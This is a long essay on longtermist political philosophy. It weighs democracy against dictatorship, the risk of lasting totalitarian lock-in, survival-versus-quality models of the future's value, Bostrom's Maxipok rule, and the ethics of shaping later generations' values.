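During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests. The government took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. In such democracies, journalists report hunger, and leaders who ignore it lose elections.

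Other evidence suggests that autocrats get worse information. Tudor describes a study that estimated economic growth from satellite images of lights at night. By that measure, dictatorships overstated their growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year. Another study associated a move to a fully free press with 1.6 more years of life expectancy.

Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) highlights a more mixed view from the economist Bryan Caplan, that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. China's response to covid fits both parts of this view. Police reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease, but the government then built hospitals in weeks and kept infections very low. It also kept its lockdowns until late 2022, long after most countries had ended theirs.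 By Tudor's figures, China had about 185 excess deaths per 100,000 people, almost the same as Taiwan (184) and South Korea (190), which avoided long, strict lockdowns.

Famines and epidemics have victims whom voters can see, but moral mistakes are harder to correct when the victims are out of sight or nobody thinks they matter. Democracies also sometimes suppress criticism of these mistakes. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives refused to consider any petition against slavery, and Southern states banned abolitionist writings. Abolitionists could still publish in the North because no single authority controlled every state's press.

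Most of democracy's measured benefits would not last long enough to matter for the far future. Even a 20% gain in income, the top of Tudor's range, is only what an economy growing at 2% a year would reach anyway in about nine years. The freedom to criticise could matter much more if people still have it when they make irreversible decisions.

### Who gains sole power?

People who fight their way to power may be morally worse than average. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus on four "dark" traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler ordered a film of the hanging of men who had plotted against him and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched it repeatedly.

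*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) used ratings from more than 1,800 scholars to compare the personalities of 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and Viktor Orbán, with those of 143 other candidates in recent elections. The 14 scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, and lower on agreeableness and emotional stability. They scored higher on the first three traits even than other right-wing candidates. But the 14 also differed from one another. Putin, for example, scored relatively high on strategic planning, according to ASCoR (2020), the University of Amsterdam's communication research school.

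An average of about six scholars rated each candidate from a distance, and they may have inferred a nasty personality from policies they disliked. All 14 leaders also stood in elections, so the study doesn't cover people who seize power by force. Elections don't keep out people with nasty personalities, though. Nai had found earlier that candidates who score high on psychopathy tend to win more votes.

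Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may notice dark traits mainly in leaders who did great harm, and that instability or extreme ideologies may explain the harm better. They also list autocrats who governed relatively well, including Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew. They cite better evidence that individual rulers matter from a 2005 study by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who looked at leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such deaths is more or less random, so a change in economic growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. Growth changed noticeably after the deaths of autocrats but not clearly after those of democratic leaders.

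Sharing power can limit the damage one person does. Suppose 1% of people are malevolent and they are ten times as likely as others to reach the top. A sole ruler then has a 9% chance of being malevolent. If five people from the same pool rule by majority vote, the chance that at least three are malevolent is 0.7%.

This calculation assumes that the five keep sharing power, but a small committee is poor protection against a malevolent member unless somebody outside it can stop him. In 1924 Stalin was one of seven full members of the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union. By the end of 1940 the other six were dead. Executioners had shot four, an assassin had killed Trotsky in Mexico, and one had shot himself when facing arrest by the secret police.

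Democracy might also affect how common such people are. Beautiful Minds' *Citizens in democratic countries have more benevolent traits, fewer malevolent traits* describes a large survey that found this pattern. But kinder people may also be better at keeping a democracy going, so the causation could run in either direction.

### Bargaining under one ruler

By itself, sharing power does not raise the expected value of the future. Suppose one person in ten has the right values. If a randomly chosen person gets all the power, there is a 10% chance that all of humanity's resources go to the best uses. If everyone shares power equally, people with the right values are certain to get 10% of the resources. When value is proportional to resources and nobody makes deals, the expected value is the same in both cases.

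Plural rule does better if people who win sole power have worse values than average. It can also do better if value has a low ceiling, or if groups with different values can trade.

Forethought points out that a dictatorship loses the benefits of this trade. A ruler who cares only about the Milky Way could give every other galaxy to people who would use it well, but they would have nothing to offer him in return and would depend on his goodwill. He might refuse because he fears they would become rivals.

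Threats are less of a danger under one ruler than under several. A ruler without rivals has little reason to threaten others for resources, because he already controls them, while competing groups might carry out their threats and destroy much of the future's value. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people are more willing than others to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining. A world divided among several malevolent dictators could therefore be worse than a world ruled by one of them.

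Because majorities can ban what minorities value, a world democracy in which 51% of voters decide everything might leave less room for bargaining than a dozen independent states, even if some of them are dictatorships. Constitutional rights help because the majority can't simply vote them away.

### Could a dictator work out what is right?

Some people expect a dictator to act fairly well in the end. He would soon have everything he wanted for himself, so he would give up little by being generous. He could live for a very long time and ask advanced AI about every moral question. If the arguments for the right view are good enough, he might come to accept them, and nobody could stop him from acting on them. An elected government would first have to persuade millions of voters who had thought about the question much less than he had.

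Suppose a ruler who accepts the right values and acts on them creates a future worth 90% as much as the best one, and any other ruler creates a future worth nothing. The expected value of one-person rule is then 3% if one ruler in 30 succeeds. It matches the 8% from plural rule if about one in 11 does, so the gap can disappear even if a dictator is unlikely to succeed.

However, whatever would lead a dictator to the right values would probably lead other people to them too. If good arguments eventually persuade most people who reflect, plural rule will also be worth far more than 8%. One-person rule is worth more only if reflection tends to lead individuals to the right values but politics stops them from acting on their conclusions.

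A dictator is also badly placed to reflect. Forethought argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify their views to opponents. A dictator never has to hear an opposing view. AI advisers could raise objections, but he would choose the advisers and could replace any he disliked. A narcissist might ask them to justify the views he already holds.

The dictator might instead give up power. King Juan Carlos of Spain inherited Franco's dictatorship in 1975 and helped turn it into a democracy. But Franco had chosen him as successor, expecting him to preserve the regime, and Juan Carlos had not fought his way to power. Dictators who did have rarely given it up voluntarily.

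### Why dictatorships have fallen so far

If dictatorships always fall, their rulers' values may not matter in the long run. Tudor argues in Review of Democracy's *Delivering Democracies* (2025) that autocracies are often short-lived. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the fall of the most oppressive ones to foreign armies, opponents at home and successors with different aims. The Khmer Rouge, for example, ruled Cambodia for only four years before a foreign army defeated them.

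However, dictatorship can survive the fall of a dictator. Egyptians forced Hosni Mubarak from office in 2011, and two years later the army removed his elected successor. In the Journal of Democracy (2026), Breza Race Maksimovic and Jamila Raqib write that mass movements still bring down dictators but have trouble establishing democracy afterwards. Even so, a series of dictators with different values leaves more futures possible than one dictator who never loses power.

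In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan estimates that regimes trying to remake human nature killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He argues that they needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A regime that could design its subjects' desires would not need this violence, and the value of the future would then depend on what the rulers wanted their subjects to do.

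In extracts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's ended in military defeat. In the Soviet Union and China, the worst period ended when Stalin and Mao died and less fanatical men replaced them. Caplan concludes that a regime's survival depends on finding successors who are as committed as its founders.

This leaves totalitarian rulers with a dilemma. Future leaders who see that people in freer countries are richer and happier may lose faith in the system. The regime could keep them from finding out, but then it would also miss new ideas and technology and fall dangerously far behind its rivals. A world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no other countries.

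North Korea suggests that rulers can sometimes live with the dilemma. The Kim family has held power since 1948 and has twice passed it from father to son. Their rule has left the country isolated and poor, and income per person in South Korea is now more than 20 times as high. A regime that ruled the whole world could be just as poor and would have no neighbour to threaten it. A reader of Caplan's post adds the example of ancient Egypt, where kings ruled for thousands of years with little outside pressure to change.

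New technology could also solve the succession problem. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan writes that revolutions select for ruthless true believers and that little improves until the whole founding generation has died. If the founders could live indefinitely, or leave AI to carry out their aims, that improvement might never come.

Another of Caplan's readers replied that a world government would deprive a would-be tyrant of the foreign enemies that rulers use as an excuse for taking extra powers. But tyrants can find enemies at home, as Stalin did when he blamed "wreckers" for the failures of Soviet industry. The stronger objection is that no regime has come close to ruling the world, and that AI could help people organise against such a regime as well as help the regime watch them.

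Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand (Econlib 2008). 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever below 1%. Both are rough guesses, and Caplan made his before recent progress in AI. If such a regime reduced the value of the future by 5 percentage points of its possible value, as in the first row of the table, the expected loss would be 0.25 points on Caplan's estimate and less than 0.05 on the other. The loss could be greater, because these estimates leave out dictators who don't try to remake human nature but still lock in their own values.

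Caplan also warns that fear of other catastrophes may lead people to create a world government, which could turn out to be more dangerous than those catastrophes. Assadi has the same worry about a world government set up to control competition. A treaty limiting one dangerous technology carries less of this risk than a government with its own army, but it also does less to control competition.

### Timing

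A dictatorship that ends before values become fixed may change the far future very little. Suppose that a dictator takes over the world today and that plural rule returns permanently when the regime falls. The loss is 5 percentage points if one-person rule is still in place when values become fixed, and zero otherwise. The table shows the expected loss for an ordinary regime, which has a 2% chance of falling each year, and for a regime like the one Caplan fears, which has a 0.1% chance each year.

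| Years until values become fixed | Expected loss if the regime has a 2% chance of falling each year | Expected loss if it has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 1.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 0.7 points | 4.5 points |
| 500 | almost 0 | 3.0 points |

An ordinary regime's effect on the far future depends almost entirely on when values become fixed. Even a fairly fragile dictatorship will probably still exist in 10 years, but it will almost certainly be gone in 500, however cruel it was. A ruler who is in power for only five years could therefore do more lasting damage than a dynasty that rules for centuries, if values become fixed during those five years.

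The example leaves out the damage a regime can do before it falls. The regime might start a war that kills everyone, or murder the people who would have argued for better values. It might also give way to another dictatorship. But people who have lived under a dictator may take more care to prevent the next one, as West Germans did when they wrote their constitution in 1949.

The ruler also has some control over when values are fixed. A dictator who expects his successors to imprison him has a reason to fix values as soon as he can, while elected leaders who expect to lose power peacefully have some reason to leave big decisions to their successors. If a dictator with a 2% chance of falling each year could fix values after 10 years instead of 50, the expected loss would rise from 1.8 to 4.1 points.

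## Is improving future values worth more than preventing extinction?

Preventing a permanent dictatorship would make the future better without necessarily making humanity more likely to survive. People who want to help later generations can't do everything, so they have to compare work on problems like this with efforts to prevent extinction, such as guarding against engineered pandemics.

### Survival times quality

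In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell use a simple model:

expected value of the future = *S* × *F*.

*S* is the probability that nothing happens before 2100 to make the future almost worthless. *F* is the expected quality of the future if humanity survives in this sense, as a percentage of the best feasible future. If people live on under a regime that wastes nearly everything of value, that counts as not surviving.

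Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, the top of MacAskill's range. The expected value is 0.8 × 10% = 8%. One more percentage point of survival raises it to 0.81 × 10% = 8.1%, while one more point of quality raises it to 0.8 × 11% = 8.8%. The gain from quality is eight times as large. Raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

The table gives the same comparison for other estimates that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable. The last column compares the gain from reaching the best feasible quality with the gain from making survival certain.

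| Chance of survival | Quality if humanity survives | Points of survival worth as much as one point of quality | Gain from perfect quality relative to certain survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 times |

Increasing the chance of survival is worth more than improving the future's quality only if one thinks humanity is closer to the best feasible quality than to certain survival. For example, if survival is 80% likely and quality is 90% of the best feasible level, a one-percentage-point increase in survival is worth slightly more than the same increase in quality.

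### What the model leaves out

Raising the future's quality by one percentage point may cost far more than raising the chance of survival by one point. If the chance of survival is 80% and quality is 10%, improving quality is the better use of money only if a point of it costs less than eight times as much as a point of survival. MacAskill and Trammell think that if their case fails, it is probably because improving quality costs too much.

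Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all by 0.1 percentage points. Hardly anyone would pay to make sure people use distant galaxies well. A participant in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) suggested that this wider support makes extinction easier to prevent, but also leaves work on values more neglected. When few people have worked on a problem, the easiest improvements may still be available.

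A single company can stockpile protective equipment or develop lamps that kill airborne germs. But setting rules for space settlement or AI rights requires laws and often treaties, and people who profit from AIs without rights may oppose such rules. This work may also take too long, though MacAskill and Trammell think it looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

Extinction is permanent, but a change in values may fade. Suppose a campaign would raise the quality of the future by 5 points if its effects lasted, and there is a 2% chance they would. The expected gain in quality is 0.1 points, which is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by 0.8 points. That is still a lot for one campaign, but the result depends on the 2% figure, which nobody knows how to estimate well.

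Survival and quality may also be connected. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be well-run, with a quality of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a quality of 1% and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that they live in the badly run world is

0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%.

MacAskill and Trammell use an example in which the saved future has an expected quality of only 1.9% to argue that the model overstates the value of survival. However, people who run the world badly might learn from a narrow escape, and better values might make war less likely. Work on values would then raise both the chance of survival and the expected quality of the future.

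If the future will be worse than nothing, making survival more likely does harm, while improving the future still does good. For this reason, a participant in *Discussion Thread* (2025), an online debate on the same question, considered work on improving the future more robust, provided it is possible at all. But the model leaves out everyone alive today. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people, which is reason enough to prevent it even if we can't influence the distant future.

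### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom proposed that people acting out of impartial concern for others should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule Maxipok.

MacAskill and Assadi argue against this rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They imagine a time when terrorists could kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. If surviving without this government is worth 100, then

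gain from survival = (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1

gain from quality = 1 × (95 − 100) = −5.

The government would therefore lower the expected value of the future by 4 points, but someone who followed Bostrom's rule would support it.

The rule works well if nearly every possible future is either close to the best or close to worthless, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Avoiding catastrophe is then the only way to make much difference. Dichotomy could be true if surviving societies converge on the best values, as Bostrom has suggested many sufficiently good societies might, or if there is a low limit on how good the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might want almost anything, and that a limit on how good things can get does not limit how bad they can get.

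Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, because futures devoted to that use would make all the rest look worthless by comparison. In one survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But MacAskill and Assadi describe a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years of no value. The guaranteed option doesn't seem worse to them, which suggests that we don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than our own best ones, though they admit that we may lack the imagination to judge.

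Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, several groups might divide up space. If one of them puts 30% of the galaxies to the best use, the future is about 30% as good as it could be, and giving that group slightly more influence makes the future slightly better. This argument is strongest if there are only a few groups. If thousands of independent groups share space, their good and bad choices might average out, so that every future in which we survive is about equally good. The main thing we could change would then again be whether we survive.

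In an online discussion of the essay, one reader objected that a rule of thumb can be useful without always being right, and that critics should offer a better one. The reader also expected that most lock-ins that rule out the best futures would leave less than a tenth of those futures' value. Such a lock-in would be an existential catastrophe, so anyone following Bostrom's rule would already try to prevent it.

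This reply fits Moorhouse and MacAskill's view that a single lasting mistake can destroy most of a future's value. But it narrows the disagreement, because anyone following the rule would then have to work on values and institutions as well as on pandemics. The two sides would still disagree about moderate losses like the 5% in the example. MacAskill and Assadi want altruists to work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

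Bostrom's rule has a political advantage, though. The United States and China can much more easily agree that neither wants humanity to die out than agree on what people should value in a thousand years.

### Spreading one's own values

The most direct way to change future values is to persuade people. Brian Tomasik, a writer who focuses on reducing suffering, argued in 2013 that this is often more valuable than preventing extinction. Suppose that 5,000 of the 500 million people competing to shape the future share an unusual moral aim. Their expected impact depends on the chance of survival multiplied by their share of influence, so a 1% increase in either is equally good for them. They need only 50 converts to increase their share by 1%, whereas Tomasik thought that an organisation with a budget of millions would be lucky to change the risk of extinction by 0.1%. The advantage shrinks as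 a movement grows, since one with 50 million members would need 500,000 converts for the same 1%.

*Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (Anthis, 2018) also favours changing values. Anthis expects the far future to be worth close to nothing on average, partly because powerful people may ignore minds very unlike their own, such as a conscious program that runs an asteroid mine. Preventing extinction gives us whatever future follows instead of no future, while widening moral concern might turn one of the worst futures into one of the best. One counterargument Anthis finds especially strong is that technical research on AI may be easier than changing society. In the forum discussion *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion*, a commenter agreed that some people should work on widening moral concern, but wanted this effort to remain much smaller than work on AI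 safety.

Christiano (2013) took the opposite view in *Against moral advocacy*, writing that changing society's long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. The main reason, quoted in *Considerations for growing the pie*, is that people with different values can use their resources either to make the future better for all of them or to take influence from one another. If they all compete for influence, their efforts largely cancel out.

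In a hypothetical example, two equally influential groups have incompatible aims, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. Each group can either raise that chance by 2 percentage points or take 5 percentage points of influence from the other. The table shows each group's expected value as a percentage of what it would get with full control and certain survival.

| | B works on survival | B spreads its values |
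|---|---|---|
| A works on survival | A: 42%, B: 42% | A: 36.9%, B: 45.1% |
| A spreads its values | A: 45.1%, B: 36.9% | A: 40%, B: 40% |

Whatever B does, A gets more by spreading its values, and B is in the same position. But if both do this, each ends up with 40% instead of 42%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone does worse because each does what is best for themselves. Christiano would often cooperate in such situations even without a realistic hope that the other side would do the same. Altruists also have a practical reason to cooperate, because they achieve much of what they do with the support of people who don't share all their values.

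A reader of *Considerations for growing the pie* was less trusting because, in their experience, successful people tell everyone else to grow the pie while arranging to take most of it. The reader preferred rules that prevent this, such as free software licences, which stop a project's leader from shutting out the people who helped build it.

Tomasik later changed his mind about his essay to the extent that it encouraged people to fight over values. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), he recommends tolerance, democracy and trade as ways for rivals to compromise. But he still thinks people should welcome arguments that help them discover what they really care about. Someone persuaded by a good argument has gained by her own standards, so this kind of persuasion need not be a contest.

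Efforts also cancel out only if someone opposes them. Two religions competing for converts may achieve little overall, but a campaign for digital minds may have few organised opponents until companies start to profit from those minds. The table leaves out anyone who belongs to neither group. If A's success would spare billions of animals, the outcome matters greatly to them, even though A's gain is B's loss.

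### Improving how people decide

Someone who isn't sure which values are right can try to improve how people choose them. MacAskill calls the goal "viatopia", a society that can steer itself towards a near-best future even though nobody yet knows what that would look like. Its people would face little existential risk, hold many different moral views and think carefully before major decisions.

Open debate helps anyone with a good argument, so people with different values have less reason to oppose it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests developing communication tools that are hard to censor, even for a government with advanced AI. But debate improves values only if people respond to good arguments more than to bad ones, and open debate spreads bad arguments too. For example, the Weimar Republic's relatively free press included the antisemitic newspaper *Der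 Stürmer*.

Delaying irreversible choices would give people more time to debate them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, started with interim agreements and replaced them about nine years later. The temporary terms made other countries more willing to join the United States. MacAskill would use the same approach for AI rights and space resources, but he warns that some of his proposals may do more harm than good.

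Waiting can be dangerous. If a delay adds a 2% risk of extinction, it is worthwhile only if it raises the expected quality of the future from 10% to just over 10.2%. That improvement seems achievable if people use the time to think, but not if one country uses it to gain a permanent advantage over those that kept the agreement to wait.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue for "institutional longtermism", the view that we should often give significant weight to very long-term effects when evaluating institutions. Institutions can do far more than individuals. The US federal government, for example, spends trillions of dollars a year. Honest and competent institutions help with almost any large problem, including unforeseen ones. They also tend to last, partly because people keep what works. Better institutions could therefore raise both the chance of survival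 and the quality of the future.

Schmidt and Barrett are more confident that institutions can help people over the next few thousand years than over millions. If humanity is likely to die out within a few thousand years anyway, those years are most of the future. If humanity is likely to last much longer, the effects of even very durable institutions may fade. Since nobody can design laws for the year 5000, they suggest making institutions "better at getting better" by encouraging experiments and learning from them. For example, Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, and supporters of women's suffrage elsewhere could point to it for the next half-century.

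### Open to improvement, open to regress

Institutions and values that can easily improve can usually also get worse. For example, Southern states learned from Mississippi's experiments in keeping Black people from voting, and copied its methods.

The same problem affects the argument for keeping humanity alive so that later generations can decide what to do with the future. 80,000 Hours defended this argument by saying that those generations will have had more time to study the question. Anthis replies that survival keeps bad options open too. The argument works only if later people are likely to choose well, so someone who doubts that they will has no reason to accept it.

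In the 80/20 example, suppose that people could fix their present values and get a future worth 40. If they leave their values open instead, there is a chance *p* that generous values will prevail. Staying open is then worth

80*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 60*p*,

which is more than 40 if *p* is above one third. Nobody can measure *p*, and people in power have a reason to underestimate it, because fixing present values may also keep them in power.

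A society can protect some values and leave others open to change. West Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abandon its protection of human dignity, but allows changes to most other provisions. This approach depends on choosing the right values to protect. The US Constitution ruled out any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. Because this protection had an end date, Congress could ban the trade from January 1, 1808. If the framers had instead protected a right to freedom for twenty years, that right would have been at risk once the protection expired.

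Some rules might make regress harder without making progress much harder. If states had needed a group's consent to take away its right to vote, Mississippi could not have adopted its 1890 constitution so easily, but Congress could still have passed the Voting Rights Act. Such a rule would not help animals or future people, who can't give or refuse consent.

### Is it wrong to shape our descendants' values?

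Even if we knew how to improve later generations' values, we might have no right to do it. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* asks what would have happened if people in the nineteenth century had been able to shape ours. We might still accept their colonial empires and their views about women, and they would have thought they were helping us. In another of the essay's examples, our descendants want to live in digital pods with AI partners, free from hunger, disease and loneliness. They might be right to want this even if we found it horrifying.

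The essay recommends acting like gardeners, who prepare the soil without knowing exactly what will grow, rather than architects, who fix the structure in advance. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* similarly argues that the future should be great on its own terms, not according to the moral opinions of people today.

However, every generation influences the next. If parents teach their children nothing about morality, the children will learn it from advertisers, governments or one another, so holding back doesn't leave them free to form their values from scratch. Cultivating good values also involves discouraging bad ones, and someone has to decide which are bad.

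Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. The charge of paternalism is therefore a strong objection to stopping adults from entering the pods, if they understand the choice and harm nobody else. It has little force against trying to prevent slavery, because the purpose is to protect the enslaved, not to improve the lives of slaveholders.

How we change future people's values matters too. Rini (2015) names Thomas Douglas, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu as defenders of using technology to direct future generations' morality, and Bernard Williams and Jürgen Habermas as opponents. A woman whose parents taught her to be kind can later decide that they were wrong. If they had designed her so that she could never question kindness, she would not have that choice, even if kindness is a good value. A harder case is a technology that makes cruelty unattractive but leaves people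 able to reflect on whether they want to stay that way. Genes and upbringing already do something like this for most people, and few of them object.
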